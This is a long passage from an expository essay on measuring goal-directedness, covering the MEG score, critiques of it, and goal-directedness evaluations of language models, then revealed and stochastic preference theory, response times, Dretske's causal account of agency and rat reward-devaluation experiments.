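- The score is never negative, and it is zero for pure chance. Its maximum is ln n added up over all the decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best one.
- A system scores zero for any goal that it cannot influence. However well a mouse's movements match tomorrow's weather, it gets no credit for pursuing sunshine.

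Since the maximum grows with the number of decisions, we can't directly compare scores from different tasks.

The first property also holds for negative multipliers, which turn wanting the cheese into wanting to avoid it. So a mouse that always goes the wrong way also scores 0.69 for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's record is an accident, and never finding the cheese is no accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. That seems worth doing, since a score for how strongly a mouse is directed at cheese should distinguish seeking it from avoiding it.

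Chance is also a weak baseline. MEG does give zero to a mouse that always goes left, because its movements, though perfectly predictable, have nothing to do with the cheese. But MEG is no better than compression at distinguishing a goal from a reflex, and a mechanism that could only turn towards the smell of the cheese would score the full 0.69.

### On the edge of a cliff

For a sequence of moves, the calculation works backwards from the last one and values each move by its immediate utility plus the utility an equally imperfect agent could expect afterwards. To find β, the algorithm compares the utility the real system obtains with the utility the model would obtain. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if the real system does worse, until the two utilities match.

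If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for many utility functions and keep the highest score. The search is small in the corridor, because the mouse can only want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. In larger worlds, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff, and loses 1 anywhere else.

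One experiment measured the goal-directedness of epsilon-greedy policies, which take a random action a fixed fraction of the time. For the true reward, the score was 2.4 when the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50%, and almost zero at 80%. With the utility function unknown, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. In both cases the score fell as the policy got worse, as a measure of goal-directedness should.

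The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and then four. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by saying that when many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence of trying. They don't discuss the small rise at the end. When the utility function was unknown, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

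The experiments also suggest that MEG falls sharply when a system makes certain kinds of mistakes. An optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8, but making one move in ten at random lowered the score to 2.4. This is probably because a softmax agent seldom makes a disastrous mistake, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour when it moves at random. To allow for a few such steps, the model has to use a much lower β everywhere. The score therefore depends partly on whether the system's mistakes fit the softmax pattern.

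### Counting the goals a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider many possible goals at once by comparing two large collections of policies. The first contains policies made by picking actions at random. The second is made by generating reward functions at random and finding a policy that is best, or nearly best, for each. A policy's score is its probability of appearing in the reward-seeking collection divided by its probability of appearing in the random one. Nobody can go through all possible reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which collection a policy came from. If the collections are the same size and the classifier gives a probability p that the policy is reward-seeking, the score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In a variant, the generated rewards apply to only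 a few states, because a simple goal is a more convincing explanation of a policy than one made up to fit it.

In small artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place, which reward-seeking policies did less. The results were less clear in a game about driving a taxi. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the actions in policies trained for the game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and their classifiers still rated the policies about as goal-directed as before. They also trained a classifier to distinguish versions of the language model LLaMA-2 trained on every token (a word or part of a word) of a text from versions trained on one or ten random tokens. Detecting this difference in training is far from detecting a difference in having goals. The ratio itself is also a concern, because it is high for policies that would serve many possible goals,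 while the mouse in the corridor may care about only one.

### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use variations of MacDermott and colleagues' own mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. All policies are then equally good at getting cheese, so MEG makes its predictions with the most random one, which chooses actions uniformly at random and can't predict better than chance. MEG therefore doesn't count random wandering as perfect pursuit of the cheese, even though no policy would do better. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem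 for MEG, because a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

The example does, however, show a limitation of MEG. A hungry mouse that searches an empty grid corner by corner is looking for cheese in the ordinary sense, but it also scores zero. This is because MEG scores a policy by what it can achieve in the actual grid, while the mouse acts on what it expects to find. We could model the grid as the mouse imagines it, with some chance of cheese in each corner, but then we would have to attribute beliefs to the mouse before we could score its goal.

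In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy has the same expected utility, so the MEG score is zero. This holds whatever arrows we draw in the diagram, although Rajcic and Søgaard think the score depends on what we mean by affecting the outcome. The score could change if we also recorded when the mouse arrived, or from which side, and let its utility depend on that.

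Deciding how finely to state a goal is harder. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. MEG can choose between two such goals only if they predict different behaviour in the situations we observe. We can test whether the mouse is after one particular piece by putting two in the grid, but there will always be another distinction we haven't tested. We saw an example in CliffWorld, where the agent's path fitted a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

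MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG depends heavily on which variables we choose. If we include a system's own actions among the possible targets, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. If we leave out what the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They also prove that if a nearer outcome carries all of the system's influence on a more distant one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. For example, if a mouse can affect next week's dinner only through what it brings about tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for the dinner. An observer can therefore measure the nearer outcome without waiting a week, but a high score can't show which of the two the mouse ultimately wants.

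In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice choose at the same time, and each smells the cheese and sees what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, which puts a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG's diagrams can't contain loops. Game theory has tools for such cases, but the observer has to assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Bluffing is also a problem, since a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be misleading its rival or may have a poor sense of smell.

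MEG only partly solves this. We can score one mouse at a time by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment. That removes the loop, but we no longer learn whether the mouse would change its behaviour if its rival did, which is much of what we want to know about a competitor.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They take this to count against Xu and Rivera. But Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier examined the activity inside a network as it ran, and was meant to detect a difference in the kind of training, so the experiment does not directly test their method.

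Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept most of this. On his view, to have a goal is to be well described as having it, and once we have chosen the variables, the environment and the rival description, how well the description fits is not up to us. The objections do show that a score means very little unless those choices are reported with it.

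### Trying and being able

A mouse may miss the cheese because it isn't trying or because it can't do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures, including MEG and the comparison of agents with devices, fail to separate the two. (Tom Everitt was also one of the people who devised MEG.) They propose dividing a system's improvement over chance by the improvement it could have made with full use of its abilities:

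goal-directedness = (actual performance − chance performance) / (best performance within its abilities − chance performance)

Suppose two mice both find the cheese 80% of the time. The first has a perfect nose but doesn't always follow it. The second always follows its nose, which is wrong 20% of the time. If finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, both mice average 0.6, and chance averages 0. The first mouse could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6. The second could not have done better than 0.6, so it scores 1. A mouse that does worse than chance gets a negative score, which also avoids MEG's problem with mice that flee the cheese.

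MEG gives both mice 0.19 if we record only where the cheese was. If we record what each mouse smelled, the one with the poor nose scores the full 0.69, because it always makes the best choice given its evidence. So MEG can allow for poor senses if the observer knows about them. Everitt and colleagues also allow for other abilities, but they have to measure those abilities separately and know what the task is. Rajcic and Søgaard mention this approach as a possible way to handle some of their examples.

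### Changed circumstances and cost

A MEG score applies only to the circumstances in which we measured it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. If they differ only in their first move, that move may take one to a part of the world where its choices reveal a goal and the other to a part where they don't. A goal that predicts well in one setting may also fail in the next. For example, "wants the smell of cheese" and "wants cheese" would predict different choices if we put the smell in an empty box. MacDermott and colleagues suggest intervening on the system's surroundings to find out which goals still predict its behavior, but they leave this for later work.

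To compute the score, the observer must also be able to run other policies in the same surroundings and see how they turn out, which is easy in a grid and hard with a wild animal. Large problems may require too much computation. If a neural network represents the unknown utility function, the search may also miss the best function, in which case the computed score is only a lower bound. This probably happened in CliffWorld, where the search reached about 34 for the one-square goal, although the true reward alone scored 37.8.

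MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a system's internal workings could eventually help with choosing variables and with changed circumstances. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues find that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals, and they argue for combining tests of a system's behaviour with an examination of its internal representations.

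## The view that goals are preferences revealed in choice frequencies

MEG starts with a goal proposed by the observer and measures how well that goal predicts behaviour. Economists usually work in the other direction, from choices to goals. In the tradition that Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a shopper prefers crisps to chocolate if she chooses the crisps when she could have had the chocolate. The observer needs only a record of what she took and what else was available. Beck (2024), who opposes this view, describes it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* as the claim that preferences are just patterns in choice.

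The pattern has to be consistent. If the shopper takes crisps over chocolate, chocolate over an apple, and the apple over crisps, no ranking of the three fits her choices. The strong axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles of any length. If her choices satisfy it, we can rank the options so that she always takes the highest-ranked one available, and any numbers that preserve this ranking can serve as her utility function. These numbers summarise her choices without describing what goes on in her head.

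### When the same person chooses both ways

The definition fails if the shopper takes the crisps on Monday and the chocolate on Tuesday, since she then prefers each to the other. Calling her indifferent doesn't solve this, because an indifferent shopper should start taking the crisps every time if we taped a penny to them, and real choices don't change so abruptly. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment with bets in which people took the option with the higher estimated utility more often as the gap in utility grew, but still not always.

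The oldest repair comes from the study of perception. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner investigated how well people tell apart sensations such as the heaviness of two weights. They make more mistakes when the weights are close. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone applied a similar idea to comparisons in general. Each option has a fixed utility, but noise disturbs the comparison, so that

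P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

Here F rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the utilities are equal. It is symmetric, so an advantage for x has the same effect as an equal advantage for y. Thurstone's noise follows the normal distribution, so if x is chosen over y 80% of the time, x's utility is higher by 0.84 standard deviations of the noise. Researchers now fit the same formula to the answers of language models.

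On this view, preferring x to y means choosing x more than half the time when offered both. Frequencies also measure how far apart two options are, which a single choice cannot do. If someone takes crisps over chocolate 80% of the time and chocolate over an apple 80% of the time, the model adds the two gaps and predicts that she will take crisps over the apple about 95% of the time. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, so the model does more than redescribe the data.

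The formula goes wrong when some options are easier to compare than others. Suppose the shopper splits her choices equally between crisps and chocolate, so their utilities are equal. Offered the same crisps with or without a penny, she takes the penny practically every time. The formula then implies that she will also choose crisps with a penny over chocolate practically every time, which is absurd. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) allow for this by making choice depend on the utility gap divided by a distance between the options, which reflects how sharply people can tell them apart. Two packets of crisps are very close together, so a penny decides the choice, whereas crisps and chocolate are far apart, so the penny hardly matters.

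### Larger menus

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for choices among any number of options. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y should stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight v, and that the probability of choosing x from a menu A is

P(x from A) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

where the sum runs over every option y in A. Writing each weight as exp(β × u) turns this into the softmax rule. The softmax mouse obeyed the axiom when its corridor gained a third arm. It was still four times as likely to go to the cheese as to the empty arm.

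A well-known objection to Luce's axiom is that it handles duplicate options badly. Suppose a shopper chooses crisps half the time and chocolate half the time, and we add the same chocolate bar in a different wrapper. The axiom implies that she will choose each of the three a third of the time. But we would expect her to keep choosing crisps about half the time and to divide the rest of her choices between the two wrappers.

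Softmax also follows from an account in which the agent maximises something exactly. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents that choose probabilities so as to maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear term, called a perturbation. In the additive version, the agent picks the probabilities p that make

Σ p(a) × u(a) − Σ c(p(a))

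as large as possible, where c is a cost that rises ever more steeply with the probability. For our mouse, which gains 1 with the cheese and loses 1 without it, let the perturbation be the entropy of its policy in bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 1 from the cheese and 0 from the entropy. One that tosses a coin gets 0 and 1. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time gets 0.6 and 0.72, a total of 1.32, and no other policy gets more. This is the softmax rule with β = ln 2.

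Other perturbations produce different choice rules. With a suitable quadratic cost, the mouse still goes the right way 80% of the time, but doubling the utilities raises this to 100%, compared with 94% under softmax. Fudenberg and colleagues show that their model is equivalent to each of two conditions on observed choices: a looser version of Luce's axiom, and an extension of the ban on cycles to probabilities. The perturbation could represent the effort of choosing carefully or, for people who randomise on purpose, a liking for variety. The formula doesn't distinguish between these, though they are quite different things to attribute to a mouse.

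### Preferences that change from one occasion to the next

Random utility models assume that a shopper's choices vary because her ranking of the options varies from one occasion to the next. The probability that she chooses x is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else available. Adding a duplicate of one option need not change how often she chooses the others. If she ranks crisps above two duplicate chocolate bars on half of all occasions and below both on the other half, she chooses crisps half the time whether one bar or both are available.

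This rules out some patterns of choice, because it implies that adding an option can never make her choose an existing one more often, a property economists call regularity. Suppose she takes crisps over chocolate 60% of the time, and takes crisps 45% of the time once we add an apple. She must then rank the apple first, crisps second and chocolate third 15% of the time. If adding the apple had instead raised the figure for crisps to 65%, that ranking would need a probability of −5%. The hedger who stops choosing gamble A once gamble B is removed violates regularity in the same way.

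With four options, regularity does not guarantee that a random utility model fits. Suppose that adding a banana instead of the apple lowers the figure for crisps from 60% to 40%. The shopper then switches from crisps to the apple on 15% of occasions and to the banana on 20%, so adding both fruits can cause a switch on at most 35%. With both available, the shopper must still take crisps at least 25% of the time. A figure of 20% would satisfy regularity but fit no random utility model.

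Saito's *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019) traces how theorists found the complete set of such conditions. In 1960 Henry Block and Jacob Marschak defined a sum for each option and menu that alternately adds and subtracts the option's probabilities in larger menus, as in the examples above. They proved that these sums are never negative in a random utility model. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if none of the sums is negative, some distribution of rankings reproduces all the choices. Two economists unaware of Falmagne's result published the same theorem in 1986.

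### A cycle with three options

Suppose the shopper chooses crisps over chocolate, chocolate over an apple, and the apple over crisps, each with probability α. When α = 1, these choices form the cycle that the strong axiom forbids. Border (2007) examines lower values of α in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*.

A fixed utility with symmetric noise cannot produce such a cycle. If α is above 1/2, crisps must have a higher utility than chocolate, chocolate than the apple, and the apple than crisps, which is impossible. If α is below 1/2, all three inequalities reverse, which is also impossible. Only α = 1/2 fits, with all three utilities equal.

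Changing preferences allow a wider range of choice frequencies. She ranks the apple above crisps on a proportion α of occasions. On each of those occasions, she must also rank the apple above chocolate or chocolate above crisps, or both. Each of these two rankings has probability 1 − α overall, so α can be at most 2(1 − α), and therefore at most 2/3. The same argument with the rankings reversed shows that α must be at least 1/3.

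Every value of α between 1/3 and 2/3 is possible. Border assigns a probability of α − 1/3 to each of three rankings: crisps–chocolate–apple, chocolate–apple–crisps and apple–crisps–chocolate. The three reversed rankings get 2/3 − α each. At α = 0.6, the first three have probabilities of about 27% each and the others about 7% each. Crisps rank above chocolate in two of the common rankings and one of the rare ones, which together have a probability of 60% (the rounded figures add up to 61%).

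Choices can form a cycle without any inconsistency on a single occasion. For example, the value of each snack on a given day could be the roll of a die. The crisps die has two 2s, two 4s and two 9s, the chocolate die has two 1s, two 6s and two 8s, and the apple die has two 3s, two 5s and two 7s. Each die averages 5, yet crisps beats chocolate, chocolate beats the apple, and the apple beats crisps, each five times in nine. Someone who always took the snack with the highest roll would choose in a cycle with α = 0.56, while valuing all three equally on average.

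A cycle at 0.6 is compatible with changing preferences but not with a fixed utility and symmetric noise, and a cycle at 0.8 is compatible with neither. Someone who cycles at 0.8 can still have goals. She might usually decide between crisps and chocolate by price, between chocolate and an apple by taste, and between an apple and crisps by health. She would then want cheap, tasty and healthy food but have no ranking of snacks that stays the same from one comparison to the next.

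Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a general test, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. List any finite number of choices, each consisting of an option x and a menu B from which someone might choose it, with repeats if you like. Choices fit a random utility model exactly when every such list satisfies

Σ P(x from B) ≤ the largest number of choices on the list that any single ranking would make

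For the cycle, the list is crisps from the first pair, chocolate from the second and the apple from the third. Their probabilities add up to 3α. A single ranking can produce at most two of these choices, because all three would form a cycle, so the axiom requires 3α ≤ 2. The axiom must hold for any person with changing rankings, because the average number of listed choices they make cannot exceed the most that any one ranking can produce. McFadden and Richter also proved the harder converse, that choice probabilities which pass every such test come from some mixture of rankings. Border shows that if all the choices are certain, the axiom implies the old strong axiom. There are infinitely many lists to check, but with finitely many options a computer can test directly for a suitable mixture by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints.

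The axiom tests consistency, and something with no preferences can pass it. Suppose that a device with no preferences picks from every menu by fair lottery. In the cycle, α is then 1/2, and Border's solution gives each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6, so the device counts as stochastically rational. MEG does better here, since it gives a purely random policy a score of zero. The device's choices between pairs would also fit a person who ranks crisps above chocolate and chocolate above apple half the time, and reverses that ranking the other half. We could tell the two apart by offering all three snacks at once, because only the device would ever take the chocolate.

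### How strongly, as well as how often

To infer that a person prefers whatever she chooses more than half the time, we must assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose that, for a shopper, crisps are better than chocolate by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions and worse by 1 unit on the other 40%. The average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2, in favour of crisps. If, instead, crisps are worse by 3 units on the 40%, she still chooses them 60% of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of chocolate. The choice frequencies are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which snack has the higher average utility.

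Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general result that, without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. They say specialists know this well but rarely mention it. If the noise can also take a different shape for each pair, even the cycle at 0.8 fits.

Lopsided noise can arise naturally. A person chooses between £1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of £20. Her utility for an amount of money is that amount raised to a power k, which measures her appetite for risk and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She gambles when k is above 1, which is 40% of the time. An observer who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the certain £1, but the gamble's utility is 0.05 higher on average.

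A strict follower of Samuelson could reply that the theorist invented the average, and that there is no fact about what the person prefers beyond her taking the certain £1 more often than not. The example is vulnerable to this reply because the calculation fixes the utility of £1 at 1 in every mood, and we could equally well rescale her utilities on each occasion so that the utility of £20 stays at 20. Her choices would be the same, but the average would then favour the certain £1 by 0.91. To say that one of these scales is correct, we need evidence of how strongly she prefers an option on a given occasion, and her choice alone does not provide it.

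### What response times add

Response times may help reveal preferences. People generally answer easy questions faster than hard ones, and they choose faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume in their model that the larger the difference in utility on a given occasion, the faster the choice, but they don't need to know how much faster.

Suppose we record 100 choices, 60 of crisps and 40 of chocolate. Within one second the shopper has chosen crisps 30 times and chocolate 10 times, and she makes the rest of her choices at two seconds. Crisps are therefore ahead at every deadline, by 30 to 10 and then by 60 to 40. We can pair each choice of chocolate with a different choice of crisps that was at least as fast. By assumption, the advantage of crisps in each pair was at least as large as the advantage of chocolate, so together the pairs cannot favour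 chocolate. The 20 choices left over are all of crisps, so the average difference must favour crisps, whatever the shape of the noise.

This is the general criterion. If F_x(t) is the proportion of the choices of x that the person makes within time t, and p is the overall probability of choosing x, then x has at least as high an average utility as y whenever

F_y(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F_x(t) for every t

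At p = 1/2, choices of y must be slower than choices of x. As p rises, the condition becomes easier to meet, and choices of y can be faster than choices of x, but not much faster.

In the example where chocolate is better by 3 units on 40% of occasions, choices of chocolate would be the fast ones. If they took one second and choices of crisps took three, chocolate would be ahead by 40 to 0 after one second and behind by 40 to 60 at the end. The criterion is therefore inconclusive, as it should be, because the times show only that the difference was larger when she chose chocolate, not how much larger. It might have been 1.1 units instead of 3, and then crisps would be better on average. So response times keep us from wrongly concluding that crisps are better on average, but they aren't enough to show that chocolate is.

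How often the criterion identifies a preference depends on how people make choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it recovers every preference correctly if the noise is symmetric, or if choices come from a standard drift diffusion model. The criterion assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. If a shopper grabs chocolate on impulse, her choice will be fast without reflecting a strong preference, a complication that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge.

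Response times have also helped to predict people's choices. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) used two existing datasets in which people chose between the same risky prospects many times. They inferred preferences from some of the choices and predicted others by comparing two options through a third. If someone chooses A over C quickly and B over C slowly, their preference for A over C is probably stronger than their preference for B over C, so they should choose A over B.

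Whether a choice counts as quick depends on how often she makes it. Suppose she chooses A over C 80% of the time. If the noise is symmetric, the difference in utility is above its average on half of all occasions, and these account for the fastest 50/80, or 62.5%, of her choices of A. The average difference therefore corresponds to the response time within which she makes 62.5% of those choices. For an option she chooses 60% of the time, the figure is 50/60, or about 83%. Comparing average response times could give the wrong ranking.

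This method correctly predicted 76% of new choices in one dataset and 72% in the other. The standard methods, which fit a particular form of utility function with a particular kind of noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. In earlier work on choices between snacks, the method using response times had predicted 81% correctly. These tests assume symmetric noise, so they don't test the criterion that doesn't require that assumption. To predict exact frequencies, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed that the noise is the same for every pair of options, and the advantage over standard methods disappeared.

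The results pose a problem for the idea that a preference is only a pattern in what people choose. Utilities fitted to choices alone did little to help predict new choices, and adding data on timing, which is not itself a choice, improved the predictions considerably. Someone could widen the definition to include patterns in timing. But we expect timing to matter because it reflects how the person is comparing the options, and the original view was meant to avoid relying on that kind of fact.

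### Choices and beliefs

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because what a person chooses depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right. Choice frequencies also depend on beliefs. A mouse that has a poor sense of smell and always follows it may reach the cheese only 80% of the time, even though there is no noise in its preferences or in how it acts on them.

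Games make the difficulty clear. Suppose Ann can take £2 or pass the decision to Bob. If she passes, Bob can either give her £3 and keep £1, or give her nothing and keep £2. Ann takes the £2 because she expects Bob to keep the larger amount for himself, so her choice does not show that she prefers £2 to £3. It depends on what she believes Bob prefers, and Bob never makes the choice that would reveal his preference.

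Hausman thinks that defenders of revealed preference reasonably wanted economic theories to be testable, but wrongly concluded that economists must not refer to unobservable states of mind.

The best reply is that choices can reveal beliefs too. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a set of choices that is rich and consistent enough. To find out whether Ann thinks rain is more likely than not, we can let her choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. If she bets on rain, we can use that belief to interpret her decision to carry an umbrella. We can also run a separate experiment in which Bob does get to choose between keeping £1 and keeping £2. The observer still uses only choices, though many more of them, and attributes beliefs and preferences together.

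This answers the objection that choices are useless without independent access to beliefs, but it assumes that £10 is worth the same to Ann whether or not it rains, and we can't test that assumption by observing her choices. If the money is worth twice as much to her when it is dry, she will bet on dry weather even if she thinks the chance of rain is 60%, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. Her bets would be the same as those of someone who values the money equally in both cases and thinks the chance of rain is 3/7, or about 43%. A similar problem arises when an observer tries to separate what a system wants from how well it plans.

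The reply also changes the view, because Bob's preference is now a fact about what he would choose in a situation that may never arise. That is a sensible meaning of "preference", but a record of his past choices cannot include such a fact, and we trust the experiment only because we think Bob will be much the same person when he takes part in it. Beck discusses another common objection, which is about causes. We ordinarily say that the shopper took the crisps because she preferred them, but a pattern made up of her choices is a poor candidate for their cause.

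## The view that goals must be internal causes of behaviour

If the shopper took the crisps because she preferred them, her preference must have existed before she reached for the packet and helped to move her hand. Many philosophers think the same is true of goals in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory of action explains intentional actions as caused by the agent's own mental states. On this view, Dennett's Martian-controlled puppets have no goals of their own because the causes of their behaviour are on Mars.

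The philosopher Fred Dretske thinks agency requires more than an inner cause. His condition for being an agent, quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), is that "the thinking must explain the doing." In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he discusses a plant that changes colour, as some botanists put it, "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske rejects this description because the plant would change colour whether or not it attracted any. Something inside the plant causes the change, but it isn't a thought about pollinators.

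A state can represent something and also have effects that don't depend on what it represents. Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The note may belong to a word, but the glass would break even if the word meant something else. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* says that we have to distinguish information that helps explain a system's behaviour from information that is present but doesn't help explain it.

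Dretske himself draws the distinction by appeal to learning. Suppose a cell in a mouse's brain fires when the mouse smells cheese to its left. At first the cell has no effect on the mouse's legs, and the mouse turns at random. Whenever it happens to turn left while the cell is firing, it gets cheese, which strengthens the connection between the cell and left turns. After many trials, the cell's firing triggers left turns. It triggers left turns rather than right ones because the firing indicated cheese on the left. Dretske calls this kind of cause a structuring cause, because it explains how the mouse came to be wired as it is. The metal strip in a thermostat also carries information and switches on a boiler, but an engineer connected it to the boiler.

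The account works even if the connection is imperfect. If the cell triggers a left turn only 80% of the time, the mouse's learning explains why the figure is 80% and not 50%. But the account assumes that when we ask why someone did something, we are asking for a cause. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* identifies this assumption as one of Dretske's starting points and questions it.

### What biologists mean by a goal

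A biologist who says that a mouse turned left in order to get cheese could mean several things. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) separates three debates in which such statements come up.

One kind of goal attribution is about processes that reliably reach an end point despite disturbances, such as a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched or a tadpole's growth into a frog. Another kind belongs to ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Here, saying that an animal turned in order to get cheese means that something like a belief about the cheese and a desire for it caused the turn. Evolutionary biologists often claim less. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, and mean only that the behaviour evolved because it helped rats to reproduce.

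The same behaviour can have a goal in one of these senses but not in another. An insect flying towards a light is heading for an end point, but ethologists use it as a standard example of mere instinct. Some plankton move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant, and experimenters can steer them with lamps. The behaviour probably evolved for another benefit that comes with the right amount of light, such as avoiding predators.

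Okasha doubts that salmon, tadpoles and people writing articles have much in common that we can see from outside. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, so it has no end point to approach. People, who are the clearest case of having goals, often lose interest halfway. If these processes all belong together, Okasha thinks the most promising reason is that each involves an inner state that represents the end point and helps bring it about. This state need not be conscious, and may be part of a mechanism that compares how things are with how they should be and acts on the difference. Whether anything in a tadpole represents a frog is controversial, and if nothing does, our talk of the tadpole's goal may just reflect a habit of seeing purposes everywhere.

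### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists cannot observe a rat's desires directly, but they can change what the rat ought to want and watch what it does. Okasha reviews two conditions that Anthony Dickinson proposed for an action to be goal-directed rather than habitual. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome, and on whether the action really causes that outcome.

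In the classic test of the first condition, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the rest of the experiment. The experimenters let one group of rats eat the food, sucrose pellets, and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After several repetitions, these rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

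The lever delivered no pellets during this final test, so a rat could not learn from the test itself that pressing now led to something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. A rat that pressed out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggered pressing, would have kept pressing as before.

Balleine and colleagues ran a more complicated version with 16 thirsty rats. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the rest had to do the reverse. Once they had learned to do this for water, they had a single 30-minute session in which it earned them sugar solution. Eight rats got the injection immediately afterwards. The other eight got it six hours later, which earlier work had shown was too late to put them off the sugar. The two groups had behaved alike during the sugar session,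 performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

In an unrewarded 30-minute test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the second action much less often than the others. If the timing of the injection made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about four times in a thousand. But the two groups performed the first action equally often.

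Balleine and colleagues come close to concluding that the first action was goal-directed and the second was not, even though only the second passed the test. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar, and half of them tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again made those rats perform the first action less but didn't affect the second. Balleine and colleagues think that the first action depends on how much the rat values the sugar, and that a rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it now dislikes it. The second action, which comes just before the reward, seems to depend on a Pavlovian process, like a dog's drooling at a sound it associates with food. So an action can pass the test without being goal-directed, and a goal-directed action can fail it because the animal hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the reward.

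### A shift in the odds

The test would work even if none of these rats stopped pressing. The experimenters compared how often the rats acted and calculated the probability of one action in each second after the other. The rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but having just performed the second did not change the probability of the first. This suggests that they had learned the order.

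We can do the same with the corridor mouse. Suppose cheese has made the mouse ill and it no longer cares whether it gets any. If it follows the softmax rule, it will now go towards the cheese 50% of the time instead of 80%. A mouse with a reflex for turning towards the smell will stay at 80%. A single turn towards the cheese is weak evidence of the reflex, since the reflex mouse is only 1.6 times as likely to make it. But the mouse that has stopped wanting the cheese is about nine times as likely as the reflex mouse to go towards it exactly five times out of ten.

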